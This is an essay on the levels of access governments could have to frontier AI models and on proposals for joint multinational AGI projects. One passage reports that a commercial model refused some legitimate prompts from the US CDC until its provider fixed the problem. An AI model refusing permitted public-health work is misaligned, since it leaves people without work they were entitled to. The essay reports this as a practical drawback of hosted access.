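# Levels of access to frontier AI in a joint AGI project, from API queries to a voice in training

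## What are the levels of access to an AI model, and what would autonomy mean?

Most people access an AI model by typing questions into a website. A company may connect its own software to a model that runs on someone else's machines, and a laboratory with enough hardware may download a model and run a private copy. Governments have most at stake with frontier models, which are among the largest and most capable general-purpose systems of their time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that a small number of firms in the United States and China produce these models, so nearly every other government depends on foreign suppliers.

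One proposed remedy is a joint AGI project. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition, but the term usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as humans can. In a joint project, several governments would together sponsor and oversee the development of such a system. No such project exists. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (November 2025), Abecassis, Barry and colleagues wrote that multinational frontier development had no direct precedent, and they took CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a model for sharing costs and governance.

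A member of a joint AGI project might receive only the access a commercial customer has today, the model itself, or a vote on how the engineers train it. Knowing how developers make and run a frontier model helps show how far apart these levels are.

### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that record these strengths are the model's weights, and training adjusts them to improve the network's output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than thirty countries and international organisations, divides the work into stages.

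Developers begin by collecting and filtering data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they train the network on billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes its behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a chosen set of examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others, based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. Post-training takes less computing power than pre-training but much more human labour. Developers also settle much of what a model will refuse and which norms its answers will follow during post-training, although the choice of data has already influenced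 its behaviour.

Developers build a system around the finished model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters that can block harmful requests or answers. Restrictions on use can therefore be in the weights or in the software around them. A government that obtains a model's weights gets its trained behaviour but not the provider's filters.

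Running a trained model is called inference. Anyone with the model's weights and enough computing power can do it. Everyone else sends requests to the provider through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. The model runs on the provider's machines, and only the answer comes back. Newer reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, use more computing power for inference than earlier models did, so a state that wanted to run its own copy would need a larger data centre.

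Training a model and running it (inference) have very different costs. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars. Abecassis and colleagues project that the price of a single leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, but they extrapolate from past growth of 2.4 times a year and warn readers to treat the figures with caution. A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, while the cost of inference grows with every user. This is the economic case for training a model together and using it separately. It also creates the problem of access, because a government can pay for a share of the training and never hold the model.

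### From structured access to a table of sharing options

Much of the vocabulary for degrees of access comes from two early-2020s papers on developers worried about what strangers might do with their models.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposed that developers let people use a model in certain ways without giving them the file, since a model is both a file that can be copied and a tool that can be used. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back or stop users from training the safeguards out of them. Withholding an essential piece of a published model either makes the model useless or only delays people. For example, Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot without the last bit of code it needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes online.

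Lending on these terms requires two kinds of control. Use controls limit who may use the model and for what. A developer can build them into the model or into the procedure for getting an account. To prevent medical diagnosis, for instance, it can turn away customers who want to diagnose patients instead of removing medical text from the training data. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from altering or rebuilding the model to get around the use controls. Shevlane thought both kinds of control worked better with a model on the developer's servers than with a copy on the user's hardware, partly because the developer can revoke a capability that later turns out to be dangerous.

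A government that uses the model is subject to all of these controls, which makes it dependent on the developer. A developer that can shut out a fraudster can also shut out a ministry. Shevlane acknowledged that governments could regulate decisions about access. In practice, that would mean the government with legal authority over the developer, which is little help to a foreign government that buys the service.

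*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) uses a review of systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022 to arrange the release options along a line with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, cloud-based or API access, downloadable, and fully open. The more open a system is, the more easily outsiders can audit and study it, and the harder it is for the developer to control the risks. Staged release does not quite fit the line, because it is more a timetable than a degree of access. OpenAI, for example, released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. Stability AI planned a similar release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked twelve days after the company opened a hosted version.

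Solaiman also separated hosted access, where a user can do little more than enter a prompt and see the result, from API access, where programmers can build on the model. Both leave a government dependent on the provider, which owns or rents the machines and can close the account, so both can be called "hosted access."

Bengio and colleagues update the spectrum to 2026 in a table of seven options that omits staged release. Fine-tuning through an API, which Solaiman had treated as an extra that some APIs offer, has its own row, with GPT-5 as the example. It falls between plain API access, for which they cite Claude 4, and downloadable weights, such as those of Llama 4 or DeepSeek R1. The rows after that cover releases of weights, data and code together, with and without restrictions on use.

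Access widens sharply in the middle of this table. Up to and including fine-tuning through an API, the provider keeps the weights. In the next row, the whole world can have them and, as Bengio and colleagues stress, nobody can recall them. The table has no row for a guarded copy for a single government. The closest arrangement in Solaiman's paper is a gated download, which a developer grants only to selected users. She considered gating unreliable as a technical mechanism for downloads because recipients can send the files on. Housing a state's copy in a secure facility would be an attempt to prevent that with locks, guards and legal agreements.

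*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out a different scale, for outside evaluators who test a model for dangerous abilities, often before its release. With black-box access, the evaluator can only query the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access adds full inspection of the internal computations and the ability to fine-tune. The scale has separate grades for how much the company tells the evaluator, including about training data, and how much time it allows. An evaluator at the top of the scale sees far more than any customer but has no part in training choices, which the scheme treats as facts for the company to disclose. A government with the same access would therefore know a lot about the model but have no power over it.

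In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a September 2026 preprint, Toh and Jain observe that release gradients and structured access both describe choices a developer makes when it releases a model. They propose that public bodies sort AI systems into three tiers and decide, in place of the company, who may use each. Apart from a ceiling on how capable a system anyone may build, their scheme also applies only to finished models.

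The published scales leave out nearly everything that happens before a model exists. This is natural for a company and its customers, because customers do not expect to direct the engineers. Members of a joint AGI project would be paying for the training, so they would have reason to want some influence over which data goes in, which behaviour the engineers reward, which tests the model has to pass, and when and to whom the project releases it. A scale for such a project needs a level that covers this influence.

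### Four levels for a joint project

Three parties matter at every level: the state that wants to use the model, the provider (the company or project that runs the model and sets the terms of use), and the host state, which has legal power over the provider or over the building where the model runs. The members of a joint project might own the provider together, but they could not all be its host. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, so most members of most conceivable projects would be using machines in another country, at least at first.

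| Level | What the state holds | What the provider holds | What the host state can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | An account, and the answers that come back | The weights, the machines, the usage records, the filters and the rules of use | A licence requirement or a ban on serving foreign users |
| Fine-tuning rights | The same, plus its own training data and a version of the model adapted to its needs | The weights of the original and of the adapted version, and the choice of which training jobs to accept | The same; a ban on the service takes the adapted version with it |
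| Weight access in a secure facility | A working copy, and day-to-day control of it within the agreement | The original, all later versions, and the conditions on copying and inspection | A ban on transferring weights or updates; also closure of the facility, if it stands on the host state's soil |
| Voice in training decisions | A right to be heard, to vote or to veto | The weights, the machines and the carrying out of what the members decide | Laws on training, testing and release that bind the project whatever the members vote |

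With hosted access, the provider keeps full control of the model. According to Toh and Jain, it can monitor usage, impose rate limits, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The host state can order the provider to take any of these steps, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it required a licence for foreign use of two Anthropic models.

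Fine-tuning rights are an exception to Shevlane's modification controls. The state sends examples, and the provider uses them to train the model further so that it better fits the state's language, law or hospital records. The provider keeps possession of the adapted version, which stays on its servers.

Weight access in a secure facility gives a state partial autonomy. The state runs its own copy of the model but may not publish the weights or remove them from the facility. If the facility is on its own soil, foreign orders would mainly threaten the delivery of the next model or the supply of chips. If it is abroad, the arrangement would be closer to reserving a room in another country's data centre. Delivering the weights may also need a licence. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time,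 with a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect, but Woodward and Rogoyski note that the underlying statute and regulations remain in force and a later administration could use them again.

A provider would have its own reasons to insist on guards. Every extra copy of the model could be stolen, and Bengio and colleagues report research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Misuse also becomes harder to prevent, because once a state runs its own copy, the provider can no longer monitor the traffic or switch the model off. The state's independence at this level therefore reduces the project's ability to intervene, and any negotiation over access will depend largely on how much of that ability the other members are willing to lose.

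A voice in training decisions differs from the other three levels because it concerns a model that does not exist yet. It can range from a right to be consulted, which obliges the project to listen, to a veto, which lets one member stop a training run or a release. It does not give a member the hardware to run the model. A state might help decide how the project trains its model and then query the result through an API, with the risks that API access brings. Another state might hold a copy of the weights in its own secure facility but have had no say in what the model was taught. The levels therefore do not form a single ranking, and a project could grant them to its members in almost any combination.

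### Six questions about autonomy

Claims about sovereignty in technology have ranged from full self-sufficiency to a preference for local suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski break sovereignty down by asking which capabilities a state controls, at which layer of the technology, and at what cost. Access to a model can be broken down the same way, with six questions: who can stop the service, who decides the permitted uses, who sees the data, who can adapt the model, who sets its trained behaviour, and who gets the next model.

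These questions arise because dependence can cause harm. Abecassis and colleagues name five harms: data theft, service restrictions, selective withholding of frontier capabilities, foreign values embedded in models, and unfavourable terms of trade.

A foreign government could copy sensitive data that users send to its models and exploit it for economic or political advantage. According to the paper, this risk is greatest in public services, because a citizen cannot opt out of the tax office the way a firm can change its supplier.

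A provider can end a service or restrict how it is used. A full cut-off depends on who can stop the service, while a ban on certain uses depends on who sets the rules. Such bans exist even for models that anyone can download. For example, the licence for Meta's Llama models prohibits most military applications. As evidence of the danger of a cut-off, the paper could cite only accidental cloud outages in 2025, but the American order seven months later was deliberate.

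If a frontier state can keep its best systems to itself, a government can infer little about its access next year from what it has today, because that depends on whether it gets the next model. Even a copy of the weights doesn't guarantee continued access to the best systems, since the copy will fall behind newer models.

Embedded values depend on who sets the model's trained behaviour. The paper uses the term for decisions about which content to favour in the training data, which behaviours to reinforce or suppress, and which cultural norms go into the answers. Every application that others build on the model inherits these decisions. The ability to adapt a model is a partial remedy, and it needs a separate question because the paper defines the vulnerable state as one that cannot independently "develop, train, or modify" frontier systems.

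There is no separate question about unfavourable terms of trade, because a high price mostly follows from the answers to the other questions. If the seller can cut off a buyer that has no other way to get the next model, the buyer will pay what the seller asks.

It is tempting to add up the answers into a score. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, two Accenture researchers writing in a personal capacity, do something of the sort for national AI policy. They rate a country between 0 and 1 on its control of data (D), computing power (C), models (M) and norms (N), and define a sovereignty index

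S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N,

where the policy weights w add up to 1 and reflect what the government cares about. They do allow for some interaction, in that spending on data and on computing power together also raises the score for models. As a guide to dividing a budget this is reasonable. As a measure of autonomy over a model in use it would mislead, because in a sum a high score in one place makes up for a low score in another. A ministry may have excellent privacy terms and a model finely adapted to its own case law, and if a foreign authority can switch the service off, both are worth nothing the morning after. The six answers have to stay separate, and some of them can cancel others. The answers can also change over time. Singh and Sengupta observe that a model which starts out sovereign can drift into foreign dependence through updates, retraining on user feedback and links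 to outside services.

The six questions cover autonomy over a model's use but not the benefit from using it, and more of one often means less of the other. Abecassis and colleagues describe the choice before states without frontier models as one between dependency and weakness. A government that adopts foreign systems depends on the supplier, and one that holds back to avoid this may fall behind in productivity, science and defence. Suppose one small country runs its tax administration and software maintenance on a hosted frontier model, while its neighbour runs an older open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers. The first country may well be better off in every year when nothing goes wrong. The neighbour can answer "we can" or "we do" to most of the six questions but gets less work out of its model.

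Autonomy in this sense is something like insurance, because it is useful when the user's interests diverge from those of the provider or the host state. Estimating how often that will happen requires judgement about foreign politics as much as about AI. A government that expects lasting agreement with its supplier can reasonably accept the benefits of access without seeking control, at least for services it could do without for a month.

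## Who gets which access in proposals for a joint AGI project?

The best guide to what members of a joint AGI project would receive is a handful of proposals from think tanks and academics. These proposals devote more pages to who would pay and who would vote than to how a member's tax office or hospitals would use the finished model. None of them divides access into the four levels, so a reader has to infer the levels from scattered promises about licences, products and votes.

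### Four classes of country in "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill, contains the most concrete plan and includes a draft treaty in plain English. MacAskill calls his project "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. He describes the note as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The project would contract one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build systems that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

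Under MacAskill's proposal, nine states would found the project. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany hold essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips. Taiwan would be an obvious candidate for the same reason, but MacAskill leaves it out to make it easier for China to join later. He leaves China out because he presumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder. Both could later become ordinary members.

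The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. The project would sell a further 23% to later members in stages to pay for successive training runs. Buyers could be states, economic areas such as the EU, or very large companies, though companies would get a share of the profits without a vote. Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 computing operations unless the project approves and can check that the model is not learning to automate AI research. In return, member states, unlike non-members, would get profits in proportion to their investment, influence over the project's decisions, and the right to buy frontier chips, meaning Nvidia's H100 or better.

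A country that stays outside the project can still be "in good standing" if it verifiably refrains from training above the same threshold without permission and does not launch cyberattacks or other aggression against members. It may then buy API access to some of the project's models and trade in AI products. The members also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty and to give it a fair share of newly valuable resources.

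It receives some of the profits as well. MacAskill reserves the last 10% of the equity for countries in good standing, and divides half of it equally by country and half by population. A country's share is therefore

e = 5%/N + 5% · p/P,

where N is the number of qualifying countries, p is the country's population and P is the population of all of them together. Suppose 150 countries with six billion people qualify. A country of 50 million would hold about 0.075% of the equity, or $75 million for every $100 billion of profit.

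Countries that fail the conditions lose all of this, and members stop trading AI-related goods with them. Trager and others earlier proposed a similar threat, in which an international organisation would certify states that meet safety standards and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews this proposal and suggests it could be a powerful incentive to sign if leading states like the United States and China adopted it. In MacAskill's version, members vote on which countries are in good standing, so outsiders have no vote on their own access to the models.

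### What the plan leaves open

The promise of API access is weaker in the appendix to MacAskill's note than in the main text. The main text offers countries in good standing "cheap restricted API access". Under the draft treaty in the appendix, they may purchase access to models that the project has "chosen to make open-access", with no mention of a low price. The treaty would not entitle a country to any particular model, so the members could keep the strongest system for themselves and open one two generations older without breaking the treaty.

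What members themselves may use is less clear still. They get everything a non-member in good standing receives, plus the profits, the influence and the chips. On a literal reading, Germany, as a founder, would have the same right as a non-member to buy queries to whatever the project opens. The founders are unlikely to accept that. They would probably use their votes to get earlier or less restricted access for their own ministries, but the draft does not entitle them to it.

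The treaty does not mention fine-tuning for any class of country. Its definition of a "secure" model suggests tight limits, because it requires that nobody can realistically alter the model into an unsafe one. To guarantee that, the project would have to screen every fine-tuning job or refuse them all. A later member that wanted to adapt the model to its own law and language would have to negotiate for the right to do so after paying for its equity.

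MacAskill is more explicit about weights. No state would get a working copy. Each founder would hold an encrypted part of the weights, useless without enough of the others, and later members would hold none. The project would own the models, and its members could vote to release a model's weights, which would presumably mean publishing them. Its data centres would all be in founding states, with half of the computing power in the United States, so users outside those states would be sending queries abroad.

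The right to buy frontier chips may be worth more to a later member than it seems, because a state with good chips can run other models, such as open-weight ones, on its own premises. The list of benefits gives non-members no such right. The main text lets them trade in "AI-related" products, which could be read to include chips, but the treaty limits this to products developed by AI.

Some of these gaps follow from the plan's basic idea. Forethought's overview, *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), says the aim is to give other countries meaningful influence over a small number of decisions and let the United States run the project day to day. The major decisions, which need broad agreement, include when to deploy a model and when to release its weights, but not the price of API access, the permitted uses, or who may fine-tune. Those last three would presumably be ordinary decisions,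 which the United States could settle alone with its 52% of the votes.

The arrangement is also interim. Definitive terms would follow within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first, so a state buying equity early would not know what long-term access it would have.

### Building the model without the United States

A different group of countries could avoid the American majority by leaving the United States out. Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of "bridge powers", their term for countries with substantial talent, data and computing power but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. The partnership would start from a weak position. By their figures, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing capacity equal to 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, against 1,079,000 for the United States. The proposal relies on planned European data centres, five of which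 should have more than 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027, and on research bets that need less scale.

They offer members more generous access than MacAskill does. Domestic firms would get "guaranteed, cheap access" to the jointly developed models. The partnership would pay for the base model, and companies in member states would concentrate on post-training, applications and specialised products. They would need at least fine-tuning rights for post-training, and serious post-training would be much easier with the weights.

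The founders would decide whether members get the weights. In a note to the blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues list the options as licensing the models, having a central body run them for members, releasing them openly, or some combination, and they assume licensing only for illustration. A licence could let a member keep a copy in a national data centre, while a central service would give members only hosted access, through a provider they partly owned.

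Members could also contribute money, computing power, data or talent, with licensing rights and access "scaled accordingly". A small state might therefore be guaranteed only modest access. Abecassis and colleagues do not specify terms for looser participants, whom the blueprint calls research partners, and they state no rights for countries outside the partnership. The blueprint argues that a partnership would share its technology more widely than a single state, which has few internal reasons to share, because members with different strategic interests would find it harder to agree on a blanket refusal. That seems right for refusals aimed at a member, but a non-member would have no one inside to object on its behalf unless a member were a close ally.

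*Building CERN for AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, sets out the access tiers in more detail. It proposes a public institution for trustworthy AI that would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years. The research programme would be broader than an AGI project but would include building large foundation models. The founders would include the UK, Switzerland and Canada alongside EU countries. Full members would get votes and access to the models in the upper security tier. Partial members would pay less and get cloud-based products and a part in non-sensitive research. The institution could suspend a member's votes, restrict its access to sensitive technology or, in serious cases such as passing technology on without permission, expel it.

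CFG combines these tiers with three stages of release, depending on how dangerous a model is. The institution would publish its models at first. Once that became too risky, it would license the weights to qualified firms in return for funding, and those firms could sell applications or fine-tuning services. If a model raised extreme security concerns, the institution would keep the weights and sell only the model's answers. Because the licences go to firms, a ministry in a member state would normally reach the model through a supplier even in the second stage. An AGI would almost certainly belong in the last stage, so a full member's access to upper-tier models would probably shrink to hosted access and a vote when the model became most valuable.

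### Shares, research results and subsidies instead of the model

Some proposals offer other countries a stake in AGI without promising them the use of it. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies, rather than an intergovernmental project, develop AGI under the laws of a host country, most likely the United States. Investors everywhere could buy shares, and so could foreign governments, up to a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. Different classes of shares could carry one, ten or a thousand votes per share, with the stronger classes reserved for founders and for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

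If such a company issued a million ordinary shares and a thousand of the strongest kind, each group would carry a million votes. A state that owned 20% of the ordinary shares would collect about 20% of the profits and cast 10% of the votes.

A foreign state that owned shares in the company would have no right to use its AI. The company chooses its customers, prices and conditions of use, and the host government can block a sale. Bostrom acknowledges that the United States might restrict sales of AI services abroad on security grounds. A foreign state could therefore own a fifth of the company and still be unable to buy API queries. It would keep its dividends and could apply pressure in other ways, such as regulating the company's business within its borders or, as a last resort, seizing any data centres there. Bostrom claims only that shareholders would have a better prospect of sharing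 in the gains than they would under a purely national project.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, go furthest in separating benefits from access. A single facility would have a monopoly on advanced AI, and signatory states would ban training runs of 10^24 operations or more everywhere else, a thousandth of MacAskill's threshold. Every state could sign and share the benefits, but only selected experts would work on the most advanced research. Signatories might have no access to the internal research, and MAGIC would vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from signatory countries. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, add security clearances, an isolated network and "strict access policies". States that refused to sign would face export controls on AI chips.

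The first benefits would be scientific results, such as a new medicine, which a signatory could receive without querying the model that found it. This is less than hosted access, but it is more secure in one respect, because a published cure cannot be withdrawn the way a provider can close an account. If MAGIC later built general-purpose systems that it judged safe, member states might deploy them and share the economic gains, though Hausenloy and colleagues do not describe the terms.

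*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sets out three ways rich AI powers could share the benefits of AI, mainly with low- and middle-income countries. They could share the inputs to AI development, such as computing power, data and training for engineers. They could widen access to finished systems through applications, APIs or openly released models. Or they could share the money, for instance through a global fund or stakes in AI companies.

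Much of the report's discussion of access is about price. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. Public subsidies, export finance or lower regional prices could help, and the price of a given amount of AI output has been falling. Dennis and colleagues discuss API access and open models, but not the intermediate option of giving a government a guarded copy of a model. They consider money the most flexible of the three benefits, since a recipient can spend it on AI or on anything else. But money cannot replace the other two for a state that wants technological self-determination, because a fund can pay for API access only if someone is willing to sell it.

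### The tiers and the levels side by side

The table applies the four levels to each class of participant. "Stated" marks what the authors wrote, "inferred" marks what follows from it, and a dash marks what they do not address.

| Participant | Hosted access | Fine-tuning rights | Weight access in a secure facility | Voice in training decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI: founding members | Stated: may buy API access to models the project opens. Inferred: earlier or wider use | — | Stated: an encrypted part, but no working copy | Stated: votes, including on limits to trained behaviour |
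| Intelsat for AGI: later member states | Stated: may buy the same API access | — | Inferred: none | Stated: votes according to equity |
| Intelsat for AGI: non-members in good standing | Stated: may buy the same API access | — | Inferred: none | Inferred: none |
| Intelsat for AGI: other countries | Stated: none, and no AI trade | Inferred: none | Inferred: none | Inferred: none |
| Bridge-power partnership: members | Stated: guaranteed and cheap. Stated as an option: scaled to contribution | Inferred: yes, for domestic firms | Inferred: possible under a licence | Stated: collective governance. Inferred: some say over training |
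| Bridge-power partnership: research partners | — | — | — | — |
| CERN for AI: full members | Stated: upper-tier models | Inferred: through licensed firms | Stated: for qualified firms only, and not for the riskiest models | Stated: votes on strategy and release |
| CERN for AI: partial members | Stated: cloud products | Inferred: perhaps through licensed firms | Inferred: none | Inferred: none |
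| MAGIC: signatories | Stated: research results. Inferred: possibly general systems later | — | Inferred: none | Stated: some influence on direction |
| Open global investment: foreign shareholder states | Inferred: as customers, if the host state allows it | — | — | Stated: shareholder votes |
| GovAI options: recipient countries | Stated as an option: applications or APIs | — | Stated as an option: open weights, with no secure facility | — |

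No proposal promises a member government its own running copy of the most capable model, though the bridge-power partnership could provide one if its founders chose to license weights to states. The other proposals usually offer well-placed members hosted access and a vote, and everyone else hosted access or money. The proposals hardly mention fine-tuning, although it is comparatively easy to grant. This is most likely because they focus on power between states and leave the terms of service for later.

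### Why the designers hold levels back

Theft is the most obvious worry. MacAskill fears that a non-member could steal the weights and carelessly build more advanced systems from them. This is one reason he proposes giving non-members benefits, since a country with cheap access and a share of the profits has less to gain from stealing. He also considers it a drawback of any international project that secrets are harder to keep when more actors are involved. Bostrom raises the same objection to a CERN for AGI, whose staff would come from all over the world, some perhaps under diplomatic protection.

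A related concern is racing, since a developer with rivals close behind cannot stop to test its systems without risking its lead. MacAskill thinks that being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable during rapid progress. If every member held the weights, each could carry on alone during a pause. Hausenloy and colleagues extend the argument to research findings. Even among signatories, they would restrict the sharing of techniques for getting the same ability out of a smaller model, because these would also make the largest models much stronger.

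These are good reasons against giving weights to many states. They are weaker reasons for withholding fine-tuning access, since the project would keep the weights. They are even weaker reasons for leaving the terms of API access vague, since a more secure contract for queries would not make it easier for a state to steal the model.

The need for American consent explains more of the detail. MacAskill gives the United States a majority because he thinks the realistic alternative is American domination with no international check. The other countries bring money, talent and chips. The Dutch, for example, could threaten to withhold the lithography machines that chipmakers need, and a group of democracies could threaten to close their markets to American AI. He advises these countries to form a coalition before they approach Washington. On this view, the founding members make sense as the countries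 whose refusal to join would hurt the project. Most countries have nothing to withhold, so they join later on terms that others have written, or stay outside and hope to remain in good standing.

Dennis and colleagues identify a further danger for those countries, which is that powerful states could use shared benefits to press weaker ones into policies against their own interests. The draft treaty's conditions for good standing are fairly narrow and are supposed to reward restraint in training and in foreign policy. But the members judge whether a country has met them, and the phrase "other aggressive action" is open to interpretation. The more a country's public services rely on the API, the harder it would be for that country to contest the members' decision.

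### The fairness of a small founding club

MacAskill concedes the main moral objection, that his founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends the group as perhaps the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control over AGI. The nine founders have less than a tenth of the world's people but would hold 67% of the equity. He thinks a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate, but less feasible and more prone to deadlock in the Security Council.

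Bostrom makes a similar defence of his shareholders. An American national project would exclude 95.8% of humanity, so even a market that favours the rich spreads ownership more widely. He supports this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone holds the same and approaches 1 when one person holds everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's share ownership and 0.96 for a project that all Americans owned equally. By the same arithmetic, a project owned equally by all the citizens of MacAskill's nine founders would score about 0.91, so the measure hardly separates the club from the stock market. (The large American stake would push the real figure up, and the 10% for other countries would pull it down.)

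Both defences depend on the baseline, since almost any sharing is better than the United States building AGI alone. The objection looks stronger when one considers who bears the risk. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that developing countries are likely to suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous AI, and a promise of dividends does not give them a say in whether anyone runs that risk. I would give this more weight than it gets in the two defences, though I see it more as a reason to enlarge the club than a reason not to have one.

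The Gini figures also measure only ownership, not use. A country could receive its full share of the profits and still have no assurance about which model its hospitals may query next year. That part of the unfairness would be easy to reduce without changing the American majority. The treaty could entitle countries in good standing to use any model that members sell commercially, at the same price. It could also give them notice and a hearing before a vote to end their standing takes effect.

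## What can a state do with a model it can only query?

Nobody has written detailed terms for hosted access to a joint project's model. The best guide is how companies provide frontier models today, including to the American military.

### One query from a ministry

Suppose a caseworker in a labour ministry wants a summary of an appeal against a refused disability benefit. She pastes the file into a program on the ministry's network, and the program sends it to a hosted model.

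The provider's servers first check the account, using a secret key that the program sends to identify the ministry. They look up which models the account may use and how much text it may send each minute. The provider can refuse the request at this point if a bill is unpaid, the account is suspended or it does not serve the country. The host state can add to the countries the provider does not serve.

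Providers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If 10,000 officials in a ministry each send 40 queries a day, and each query and its answer total 3,000 tokens, the ministry uses 1.2 billion tokens in an eight-hour day, or 2.5 million a minute. If the provider's limit is lower, some requests will be delayed or fail.

The ministry's program puts a system prompt in front of the caseworker's text. The prompt gives standing instructions on the applicable law and the tone and length of the answer, and the ministry can rewrite it at any time. But the provider trains the model to follow such instructions only within the provider's own rules.

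An input filter then scans the text. It is often a smaller model that the provider trains to spot requests for help with, say, a cyberattack, and it can block a request or flag it for review. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, a consultancy's advice to business customers about two Anthropic models, warned that Anthropic alone sets the scope and sensitivity of these filters.

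If the text passes, the model runs. The provider chooses the version and the hardware, and when the machines are busy it decides whose requests go first. The model may decline to answer, since developers train some refusals into the weights. An output filter checks the answer and can withhold it or cut it off partway.

The provider records at least the time, account and number of tokens for each query, and often the full exchange. Courts and security agencies in the host state may be able to demand these records. The provider also sets the price and charges for both input and output tokens, usually including reasoning steps that the user never sees. If a ministry's credit runs out, the provider rejects its queries.

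### What the ministry controls

The ministry can choose what the model reads before it answers, using a technique called retrieval. The ministry's software searches its statutes, guidance and past rulings for the passages closest to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model can then work from current national law instead of what it learned in training, and it does not need retraining when parliament amends the law. The document store can stay on the ministry's machines, but the retrieved passages leave with the query.

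The ministry also controls the software around the model. It can remove names and identity numbers before sending data to the model, decide which databases the model may open, keep its own log, and require an official to sign every decision. It can also test each new version on a few hundred old cases with known outcomes before staff start using it.

Finally, if its engineers have kept the model replaceable, the ministry can send the same queries to another provider, though prompts that suit one model may work badly with another. A second supplier protects the ministry better against a company's decisions than against a government's, because many of the leading suppliers are American.

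### What the provider controls

The provider writes the usage policy, the part of the contract that lists forbidden uses. It also trains the model and runs the filters, so it can enforce much of the policy without going to court. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three such layers of protection on the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude: Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept the policy.

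These protections can obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem after learning of it, and the court found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. But the CDC needed Anthropic's help, and a small foreign health ministry might wait longer to get it.

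Version changes also follow the provider's timetable. Anthropic cannot patch a model like ordinary software, and has to train a new one to replace it. *Covered Models*, an Anthropic help page that sets special rules for its most capable models, lists Claude Fable 5 with the date 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 with 31 August and Fable 5.2 with 9 November. A ministry that needed three months to test and approve each model would still have been reviewing Fable 5 when Fable 5.1 appeared, and Fable 5.1 when Fable 5.2 appeared.

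All three were still on sale in November, but providers eventually retire old models. After the retirement date, queries to the old version fail and the ministry has to switch to the replacement, whether or not it has passed its tests. Filters are separate software, so the provider can adjust them without changing the model's name. The provider also decides how much capacity customers get, since it divides a limited stock of chips between them and its own research.

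### Thirty days of stored conversations

Before Fable 5, some business customers had zero-data-retention agreements, under which Anthropic did not keep their prompts and answers. With Fable 5, Anthropic began storing every prompt and answer for at least 30 days. It then deletes them unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires keeping them. The rule also applies to customers who reach the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so a ministry could not avoid it by buying from a cloud company.

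According to Forrester, the new rule overrode zero-retention agreements that customers had negotiated. Customers could keep their old terms on older models, but to use the new model they had to switch on storage for the part of their account that would use it, as Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains. The labour ministry would therefore have to leave a stranger's medical history with a foreign company for a month or do without the better model.

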